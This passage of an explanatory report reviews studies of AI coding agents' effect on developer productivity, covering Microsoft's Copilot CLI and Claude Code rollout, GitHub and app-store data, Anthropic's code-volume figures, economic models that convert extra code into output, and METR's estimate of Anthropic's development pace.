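Engineers who had used Copilot heavily in their editors were more likely to try the command-line version but slightly less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to return to. Those who already submitted two or more pull requests a week were more likely to try it and to keep using it. Years at the company made almost no difference. Active coders were therefore overrepresented among those who took up the agent, and a company that pushes everyone else to use it may see a smaller gain.

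Among users of either agent, mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. When grouped by length of service, people in their first year gained the most. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone with less than six months at Microsoft, but they warn that the remaining first-year employees may still have been learning the job, which would raise their output with or without an agent. Although junior engineers seemed to gain more, they were slightly less likely than mid-level engineers to try Copilot CLI.

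The researchers also surveyed people who had attended an internal event about these tools and received 609 responses. One senior developer wrote that a coding assignment often took five to ten prompts to clarify, then several more to fix errors, with each round lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The clarifications alone could therefore take more than two hours. The developer still found the agent useful because they could do reviews and attend meetings while waiting. An agent can save a developer's working time this way without finishing the task any sooner.

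### A larger gain for Microsoft's own product

Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they did not. The gain was 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code. The intervals (23.0% to 26.8% and 9.4% to 13.6%) are too narrow for chance to explain the gap. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result surprising, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work.

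The researchers offer two explanations. Engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's systems better because Microsoft owns GitHub and could influence how the tool was built. Both are plausible, and the first would mean the comparison is not a fair test of the tools. If engineers gave Claude Code the larger jobs, for example, they would have merged fewer but bigger pull requests. Nobody assigned engineers to one tool or the other, and some divisions received Claude Code earlier through a separate programme. The researchers also counted only pull requests on Azure DevOps, one of the systems that host Microsoft's code, so they missed work stored elsewhere.

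Microsoft had a direct interest in this comparison. Murphy-Hill and colleagues state that their employer sells AI tools, encourages their use and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They say that nobody explicitly pressured them, but that their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. This could happen without dishonesty, because researchers have to choose which weeks to include, which engineers to exclude and which measure to report, and people who expect a product to work may question a favourable result less closely.

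The timing adds to the concern. Shortly after the study's data end, on 29 April, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers and move them to Copilot CLI. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* relays reporting by The Verge that developers had preferred Claude Code. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on one tool it could adapt to its own needs, but sources also mentioned cutting costs before the financial year ended in June. The study appeared in July, and its result favoured the tool Microsoft had kept.

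Heavy use can exhaust a budget even when a tool works, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Claude Code failed to save time. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, notes that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. The pressure to use in-house tools continued, however. Kanchwala, in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, cites a report by The Information that Microsoft cut its planned $1 billion in annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third.

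The conflict of interest casts more doubt on the comparison between tools than on the overall gain of 24%. The researchers published a placebo test that could have undermined their findings, and they describe their weaker results as associations. But the Heilman study is not independent support, since all three of its authors work at Microsoft and one, Murphy-Hill, also led the rollout study.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, also found that AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. The study used data from Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering work and that checked the paper only for confidential information. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Microsoft's study counts pull requests merged within 28 days, so a review delay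 lowers its count only if it delays the merge beyond that cut-off.

### Why the gain lasted when Cursor's faded

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found that open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor had a gain in commits that disappeared within three months. It compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 others that used the same main programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months. The study identified the adopters by the settings files that guide Cursor's AI. Commits rose by 55% in the first month after adoption and by 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. But warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% on average and a measure of the code's complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted.

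Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Cursor study's results differ from Microsoft's. One is that the study averages over whole projects. Keen developers adopt a tool first and less enthusiastic ones follow, so a project's average gain can shrink even if no individual's does. This explanation is weak for the typical project in the sample, which had only three contributors. It also doesn't easily explain why the early gain faded in projects where the people who had set up Cursor wrote at least 80% of the commits.

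The other reason is plausibly that the tools of 2026 are better, but evidence from the years in between is mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. In projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by an average of 36%, and activity stayed higher for at least six months. In projects that already used AI editors, the average rise was only 3%, and lines of code showed no gain. By the sixth month, commits in these projects had fallen about 35% below the expected level. Microsoft's engineers had long used AI in their editors, so by this comparison their gain should have been small and brief.

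But the second group had only 117 projects, and the interval around its 3% runs from about −14% to 23%. The result makes Microsoft's 24% look less typical but doesn't contradict it.

Better models alone also seem an unlikely explanation. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to the older Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed, whereas adopting an agent in the first place had a much larger effect. Both models were recent, so the episode can't show how the agents of 2026 compare with the Cursor of 2024, but it suggests that how developers work with a tool matters more for merged code than small differences between models.

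He, Miller and colleagues suggest two other causes for the fading. More complicated code could slow later work, but they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by only 42%. They also think many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, which supports this explanation, although people are also more likely to edit settings when they are working hard on a project.

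The difference from Microsoft is probably best explained by volunteers abandoning the tools. They can drop a tool whenever it annoys them, while employees have colleagues and managers who use it and an employer that wants them to continue. Companies may also catch more bad code through compulsory reviews and testing. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure code complexity, and their 16 weeks of data cover too short a period to show whether complexity would eventually slow Microsoft's engineers down.

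## From code written to software released: 100,000 GitHub developers

Microsoft's rollout study counted merged pull requests, so it can't show whether customers received more software. Demirer and colleagues measured the output of developers on GitHub at six stages, from lines of code to releases, and used data from four software marketplaces to see whether people used the new software.

### A comparison with the previous year

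The autocomplete users in the study subscribed to GitHub Copilot in the second half of 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. The agent users started in 2025 with Claude Code, Codex or one of Copilot's two agents. Microsoft's records showed who used Copilot, and the researchers identified the other users through traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads a settings file called CLAUDE.md, so the researchers used the date a developer first changed such a file as the date the developer adopted the tool.

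The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted any of the tools in the study. For someone who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025, they looked at non-adopters who had submitted a pull request on 10 June 2024 and picked the one whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. For autocomplete and Copilot's agent in the editor, they matched people by week instead of by day and required both developers to have made a commit and a pull request that week.

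The researchers then divide each developer's weekly output by its average over the eleven weeks. If the adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 (2.25 times as many) and her match goes from 4 to 5 (1.25 times), the estimated effect is the difference between the two ratios, a gain of 100%.

The study uses matches from the year before for two main reasons. Many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, which would make the tools' effect look too small. And developers who still had not adopted an agent by 2025 may be less productive in general, which would make the effect look too large. Using the same time of year also balances out holidays and other seasonal patterns. But anything else that made developers more active in late 2025 than in late 2024, such as better chatbots, counts as an effect of the agents.

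Adopters' output followed the same course as their matches' in the eleven weeks before adoption. But a busy period could still have begun at adoption, so the researchers ran the same comparison for two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Both groups of adopters were much more active at first. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were 14% above the expected level for GitHub Pro adopters, which was not statistically significant, and 23% above it for Docker adopters. Agents working beside the developer raised commits by 109% over the same period. Even if busy periods explained all of Docker's 23%, a gain of about 86% would remain.

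The check is less reassuring for autocomplete. Docker adopters submitted 22% more pull requests and had 12% more releases, compared with 11% and 10% for autocomplete adopters. Autocomplete may still have had an effect, since Docker itself may make developers more productive, but this method can't clearly distinguish gains as small as autocomplete's from the effect of a busy period.

Demirer and colleagues also say their estimate of 36% more commits with autocomplete is consistent with the 26% from the Copilot trials at three companies. But those trials counted pull requests, for which Demirer and colleagues estimate an increase of 11%. The trials' interval is wide enough to include 11%, so the two studies don't conflict, but their estimates for pull requests are further apart than 36% and 26%.

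### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column gives output as a multiple of the level without AI.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working beside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
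| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

The combined figures are the sum of the three gains. For lines of code, the total gain is about 1,630%, or 17.3 times the original amount. The researchers did not observe a rise that large in any one group of developers, because the autocomplete figures describe people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures describe people who started in 2025. If the gains from autocomplete and agents multiplied instead, commits would reach 3.3 times the original level, but releases would still reach only about 1.3 times.

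Agents working alone open pull requests themselves but can't publish releases. This fits their large effect on pull requests and explains why there is no figure for their effect on releases.

The 20% rise in releases is an average across tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters and by 38% among adopters of Copilot's cloud agent, but hardly at all among users of Codex or of Copilot's agent in the editor. The tools themselves may explain some of this gap, but the people who chose them also differ. Someone who writes a settings file for Claude Code has probably already decided to use it seriously, whereas Microsoft's records include people who tried Copilot's agent once.

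Better models also seem to have increased the gain. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The earliest autocomplete users had no significant model upgrade during the period studied, and their gain did not grow. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later rise came more from better models than from practice. The data from the company with the doubling mandate could not separate these two effects.

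How the researchers count releases affects how much the gains appear to shrink. Each week, they take the projects a developer has contributed to in the past twelve weeks and count those that published at least one release. A release counts even if someone else published it, and several releases of one project in the same week count as one.

This count can miss gains. If the accounting-software firm publishes a release every month, and AI lets it include three new features instead of just the invoice button, customers get more but the number of releases stays the same. The count can also rise even if no project releases more often, because a developer who starts contributing to a second project gets credit for that project's releases too. Developers worked on 26% more projects with agents working beside them, which could by itself account for the 20% rise in releases.

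### Why extra code is worth less without extra review

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort, such as reviewing or testing. The formula is

$$y_s = \left[\alpha\, y_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, e_s^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *y* is the output of stage *s*, *e* is the effort put into that stage, and α is the weight on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ doesn't change with the amount of each input. If σ is very high, plentiful code can almost replace review. If it is close to zero, a team with ten finished features and time to review two can ship only two. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which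 is close to the second case.

A simplified example shows what this value implies. Suppose there is one stage with two inputs, code and human effort, which have equal weights and both start at 1. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output becomes

$$\left[0.5 \times 2.8^{-3} + 0.5 \times 1^{-3}\right]^{-1/3} \approx 0.523^{-1/3} \approx 1.24$$

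With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and output reaches only 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. This illustration is simpler than the researchers' full model, which links six stages and gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as other values in the same example show.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2.8× the code | Output with unlimited code |
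|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is the same as in the simpler speed-up formula when coding takes half the working week.

The researchers chose the two values in their full model to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only at the first stage. If lines of code rise by 228%, the model gives increases of about 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These are close to the measured gains. The model implies that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Agents raised releases by more than that because they also help at later stages. When the researchers modelled agents that work beside the developer as if they only wrote lines of code, the model underestimated the gains in files, commits and pull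 requests by about two-thirds.

The value of 0.25 is much less certain than the general idea. It depends largely on the steep first drop, from 228% more lines to 51% more files, and lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate. Demirer and colleagues argue that wordy AI code can't explain the autocomplete result because developers accept or reject every suggestion, but developers can accept longer code than they would have written themselves. Adopters of GitHub Pro and Docker also wrote about 180% more lines, with much smaller gains at the later stages, so a similar drop appears even without AI. The researchers call the calculation suggestive.

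The model also assumes that human effort stays fixed at every later stage. In practice, a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing, which can raise output above the limits in the table. The company with the doubling mandate instead let AI do more of the reviewing and sent fewer changes to people.

Some checking is hard to delegate because it requires knowledge that tests don't capture. In *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Producing more code like this is of little use unless the physicist also has more time to check it.

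Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests using AI to summarise meetings and cut approval paperwork. This advice follows from the model, but the study did not test whether companies that take it release more software.

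### Whose output rose

The study averages individual percentage gains, which gives as much weight to an occasional contributor as to a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. This matters because, before adopting Claude Code, the typical adopter made only about three public commits a week.

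For agents working beside the developer, the researchers also divided people into tenths by their earlier output on each measure and estimated the gains from raw counts. In the most active tenth, commits rose by 12% and pull requests by 9%, but releases did not rise. In the next tenth, pull requests rose by 26%, close to the 24% that Microsoft found among engineers who code regularly. The method makes a large difference here too. Averaging each developer's percentage change within the most active quarter gives a 62% rise in commits. The lower figures are probably more relevant to a company interested in total output.

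The study also misses most company code because it covers only public projects. When the researchers checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, it had identified just 24% of the people who used agents that work on their own. The other 76% used them only in private projects. For the identified users, 73% of agent use was in public code, so the study gives a fairly full picture of those people. It does not show whether someone maintaining a bank's private software gains as much, or whether the bank's release process holds back more of the gain.

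In an earlier study of public code, *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues reported a much smaller gain. They found that AI had raised US developers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. Their examples of human code were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To produce AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second write new code from the description.

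By the end of 2024, the program attributed 29% of US developers' new Python functions to AI. The researchers then compared each developer's commits in quarters with more and less AI-written code. An increase from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among experienced developers. Early-career developers had no significant gain, although AI wrote 37% of the code by GitHub's newest members, compared with 27% for its longest-standing ones.

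These data end before coding agents came into use, so the closest comparison is with the 36% gain that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. The 3.6% gain is smaller partly because it describes people who use AI for less than a third of their code. But even if the gain grew in proportion to use, someone who wrote all their code with AI would gain only about 12%. Measurement error probably explains another part of the gap. If the program misjudges how much AI a developer uses, the link between AI use and output looks weaker than it is. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates rose substantially when they corrected for this.

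Daniotti and colleagues also tested their method on years before AI coding tools existed, when any code it labelled as AI-written had to be a false alarm. In a 2025 draft, which put the overall gain at 2.4%, they reported that these false alarms did not predict output. They also acknowledged there that their design was not optimised for identifying cause and effect. The true gain from the early tools probably lies between the two studies' estimates, since measurement error lowers one of them and busy periods may raise the other.

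The two studies classify developers differently, which may explain why they also seem to disagree about who benefits. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, but an expert who contributes to public code once a month would count as inactive in their study and experienced in the other. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. By contrast, the first Microsoft trial found larger but uncertain gains for junior staff, so the evidence from these early tools does not settle who benefits most.

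### More apps but no more use

Total activity on GitHub has grown in line with the results for individual developers. From early 2025, merged pull requests and new projects both rose well above their earlier trends, and pull requests rose more. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits carried Claude Code's signature. The real share written with Claude Code is probably higher, because developers often submit its work under their own names.

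To see whether this activity reached customers, Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces. The Apple App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although this increase began in 2024, before agents. On Google Play, the number of new apps had long been falling and reached about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

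The researchers then added up the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on Apple's store because Apple does not publish download figures. Total use was roughly flat on the two phone stores and fell on Chrome, where it had already been falling. The share of new apps with almost no audience also rose. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and on Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

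Use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are not very good. AI makes it easier to write and publish an app, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Developers may also be building apps that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. If so, flat use is another case of gains shrinking at the stages where people do the work.

The other explanation is that the apps are as good as before but compete for the same amount of attention. People have limited time, and search rankings and recommendations can promote only so many products. If so, faster development would not increase total use, even if every stage of production sped up. That would also affect how many programmers firms want to employ. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

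They also conclude that the figures rule out better choice for consumers, but that seems too strong. If the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people could be switching to apps that suit them better without using more apps. An app that someone builds for herself and a few colleagues would also count as having almost no audience, even if it saves them hours every week.

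Use of new apps may also lag behind their release. The data cover barely a year since agents became common, and a new app can take longer than three months to attract users or to improve in response to their comments. Downloads and ratings are weak measures of how well an app works or how much it is worth to its users. The usage figures also exclude improvements to older products, which make up much of company programmers' work. If the accounting firm adds its invoice button to software it has sold for years, these figures will not count the button's use.

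## Anthropic and OpenAI on their own engineers

The most extreme figures on AI-assisted coding come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and use them more heavily than almost anyone else. Their engineers often work with new models before customers can buy them, so other firms shouldn't expect the same results even if the numbers are right. Both companies also gain from reporting impressive numbers. Anthropic put its highest one in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so Anthropic's count of code is probably accurate, but it can still be a poor guide to time saved.

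### From 1.5 times to 45 times

Anthropic's main figures measure different things. The last column of the table shows the time saving each would imply if engineers' hours stayed the same and the whole increase were real output.

| Published | What Anthropic measured | Figure | Implied time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Staff's own estimate of their productivity | about 1.5× | 33% |
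| December 2025 | Merged pull requests per engineer | 1.67× | 40% |
| June 2026 | Staff's own estimate of their output (median, March 2026) | 4× | 75% |
| June 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8× | 88% |
| October 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | over 45× | 98% |

The two figures from December 2025 are the smallest and are fairly close to each other. In the same survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they used Claude for. Any rise in output consists of work that would not otherwise have been done, so this share doesn't necessarily mean that much of the gain went into extras. If an engineer completes 15 tasks in the time that ten used to take, five of the 15, or a third, are additional. It is still unclear how much the additional tasks are worth.

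Anthropic gives an example of such work in its June report. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Customers got a more reliable service, but Anthropic did not save four years of work, because by its own account nobody would have made the fixes by hand.

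The eightfold figure also depends on how the count is done. The introduction to Anthropic's report compares today's engineers with those of 2021 to 2025, while the body compares them with those of 2024. Code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose in 2025, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold against both periods. Anthropic attributes the figure to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. A few people who run many agents can raise that average a lot. If nine engineers in a team of ten double their code and the tenth produces 62 times as much, the team's average is eight times the old level.

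By Kwa's account, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on the amended S-1, gives the figure for the third quarter as more than 45 times the daily average for 2024. If the measure stayed the same, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, after rising by about 40% in the previous three. Better models may have caused some of the latest rise. A broader definition of code could also have contributed, because the June figures cover only lines merged into production, the software in use, and leave out scripts and experiments.

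### The share of code that Claude writes

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and according to the S-1, Claude's share was over 90% in September. Several outlets put the September figure in their headlines, including LeMagIT (*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026) and Europa Press (*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

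As Redwood Research objected, nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into time saved. The share also doesn't show how much code a team produces. If Claude writes 90% of a team's code, the team could be producing 1,000 lines a week, 100 of them by hand, or 10,000 lines, 1,000 of them by hand.

The share and the total do, however, allow a rough check on what Anthropic is counting. If code per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is 4.5 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing more than four times as much as before. Either Claude's true share is well above 90%, or the count includes a lot of code that neither Claude nor the engineers wrote. Anthropic supports both explanations in a footnote to the June report, which says that its system for crediting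 code to Claude has gaps and that the uncredited lines include code that other programs generate automatically.

Anthropic has since proposed a measure that is closer to working time. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the index weights each task by the human time it takes. If that 26% had taken no human time and nothing else had become faster, the same work would have taken 74% of the hours, and output per hour would have risen by about 35%. The real gain could be larger, since people also use Claude on the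 tasks they lead themselves. But Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, so the result depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

### What staff say and how Anthropic asks

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, than they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording is better than most because it excludes what METR calls Cadillac tasks.

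Anthropic, however, expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower. It cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and it thinks many respondents did not consider the definitions carefully. Still, it finds the general claim plausible, partly because lines of code also rose. This is weak support, since the people who feel faster are also producing longer code.

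METR was more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its model Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In a May review, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, slanted or unclear framing, and overly coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model. In its updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey, so outsiders could not have found the miscounted answer.

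The poll of 130 is large enough that the complaint about sample size doesn't apply. But respondents still had to imagine their work without AI, which is hard and probably gets harder as people forget what it was like.

### Turning eight times the code into output

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more valuable Anthropic's researchers had become if they really were producing eight times as much code. He treats the value of their work as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing up results:

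$$Y = q_{\text{code}}^{\beta} \times q_{\text{other}}^{1-\beta}$$

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa assumes that half of the time went into coding and that AI has not helped with anything else. If *M* is the increase in code and *U* the increase in total output, then

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

This is higher than the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when coding takes half the week, because Kwa also counts the value of the additional code. Amdahl's law still applies to a project that was already planned. With coding eight times as fast, work that took a week last year would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, a time saving of 44%. So even if every assumption holds, an eightfold rise in code would let Anthropic finish a fixed set of work somewhat less than twice as fast.

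The result depends heavily on β. A β of one half is about the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable for research staff, and he says a thorough analysis should vary it. Microsoft's researchers estimate that writing new code takes 15% of the day. If β is 15%, eight times the code would multiply output by only 1.4. The factor is 1.9 at 30% and 3.5 at 60%.

The formula also counts every new line as equal to an old one, and Kwa gives three reasons why they may not be.

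The first is wordiness. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor without doing more, the real increase in code is 8/1.83, or about 4.4 times, and the gain in output falls to about 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that the effect is much bigger than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the amount of code was 2.5 times the old level, and he has seen no sign that newer models are much wordier. But he adds that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which would let it grow even longer.

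Some of the code may also be worth little. Kwa mentions an AI that redid a colleague's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. He supposes such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If half of the eightfold total is worth 10% as much, the useful amount is 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 times the old level, and output again rises by a factor of about 2.1.

Finally, people may spend too much time on coding because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and researchers respond by coding for 80% of the week instead of 50%. They produce 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code, as Anthropic reports, but only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as much of everything else. By Kwa's formula, their output is √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8 times the old level. It would have been √5, or about 2.2 times, if they had kept their old schedule. This problem probably grows the most of the three as the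 tools improve.

AI also speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code that an expensive training run depends on. When Kwa allows for that, his estimate drops from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the estimate drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Any help from AI with non-coding work would raise the estimate. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would be 3.2. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5.

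Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR who worked on its developer trials, thinks a twofold gain is plausible but that Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which by the same formula means only 1.6 times the output. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong objected that, in their experience, easier coding lets a company test more product ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before. If that holds for research too, the additional experiments will be worth less than the ones researchers would have chosen first.

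### Why the conversion fails at 45

The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, which is only a guess. Kwa therefore also tried other values in the constant-elasticity formula, the one that Demirer and colleagues used for releases. Researchers in this version divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way produces the most value. If *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding, then

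$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \quad \text{and} \quad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Anthropic reports *M*, and the two equations then give *g* and *U*. If β is 0.5 and σ is 2, for example, the equations become *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* = 2*g*²/(*g* + 1). An *M* of 8 gives *g* = 4.8 and *U* = 2.9, and an *M* of 45 gives *g* = 23 and *U* = 12. The table shows the solutions for three elasticities.

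| Elasticity | 8× the code: coding speed-up | Time then spent coding | Output | 45× the code: coding speed-up | Time then spent coding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× | 550× | 4% | 3.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× | 45× | 50% | 6.7× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× | 23× | 96% | 12× |

When researchers produce eight times as much code, the elasticity hardly matters. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce that much. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding and need a much smaller speed-up. The two effects almost cancel, and Kwa shows that they cancel most closely when *M* is near *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold figure.

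Forty-five is far from it, and the answer ranges from less than four times the output to twelve times. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast coding could not more than quadruple output, because people would still have to do everything else. With an elasticity of 2, output keeps growing with the amount of code. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for open-source developers would limit output to about 2.5 times, although their estimate covers the steps of releasing software, not research.

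Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its engineers divide their time. They seem unlikely to spend as little as 4% of the week directing and checking code, or as much as 96%, so the true figure is probably not at either end of the table. Wordy or low-value code would lower all three estimates, and both are more likely when code per engineer has risen so fast.

The time saved on a fixed plan varies much less. Coding took half of the old week, and at a speed-up of 23 times or more it takes almost no time, so the saving is between 48% and 50% in all three cases. Going from 8 to 45 times the code adds at most about eight percentage points to the saving. The rest of any gain comes from doing more work or different work.

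### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was helping Anthropic build better models sooner, which counting code can't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

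METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

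METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 90% is due to AI, then AI alone raised the pace by about 70%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because the tests mostly use tasks with clear answers. Models may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to score, which includes much of what a software team does for its customers.

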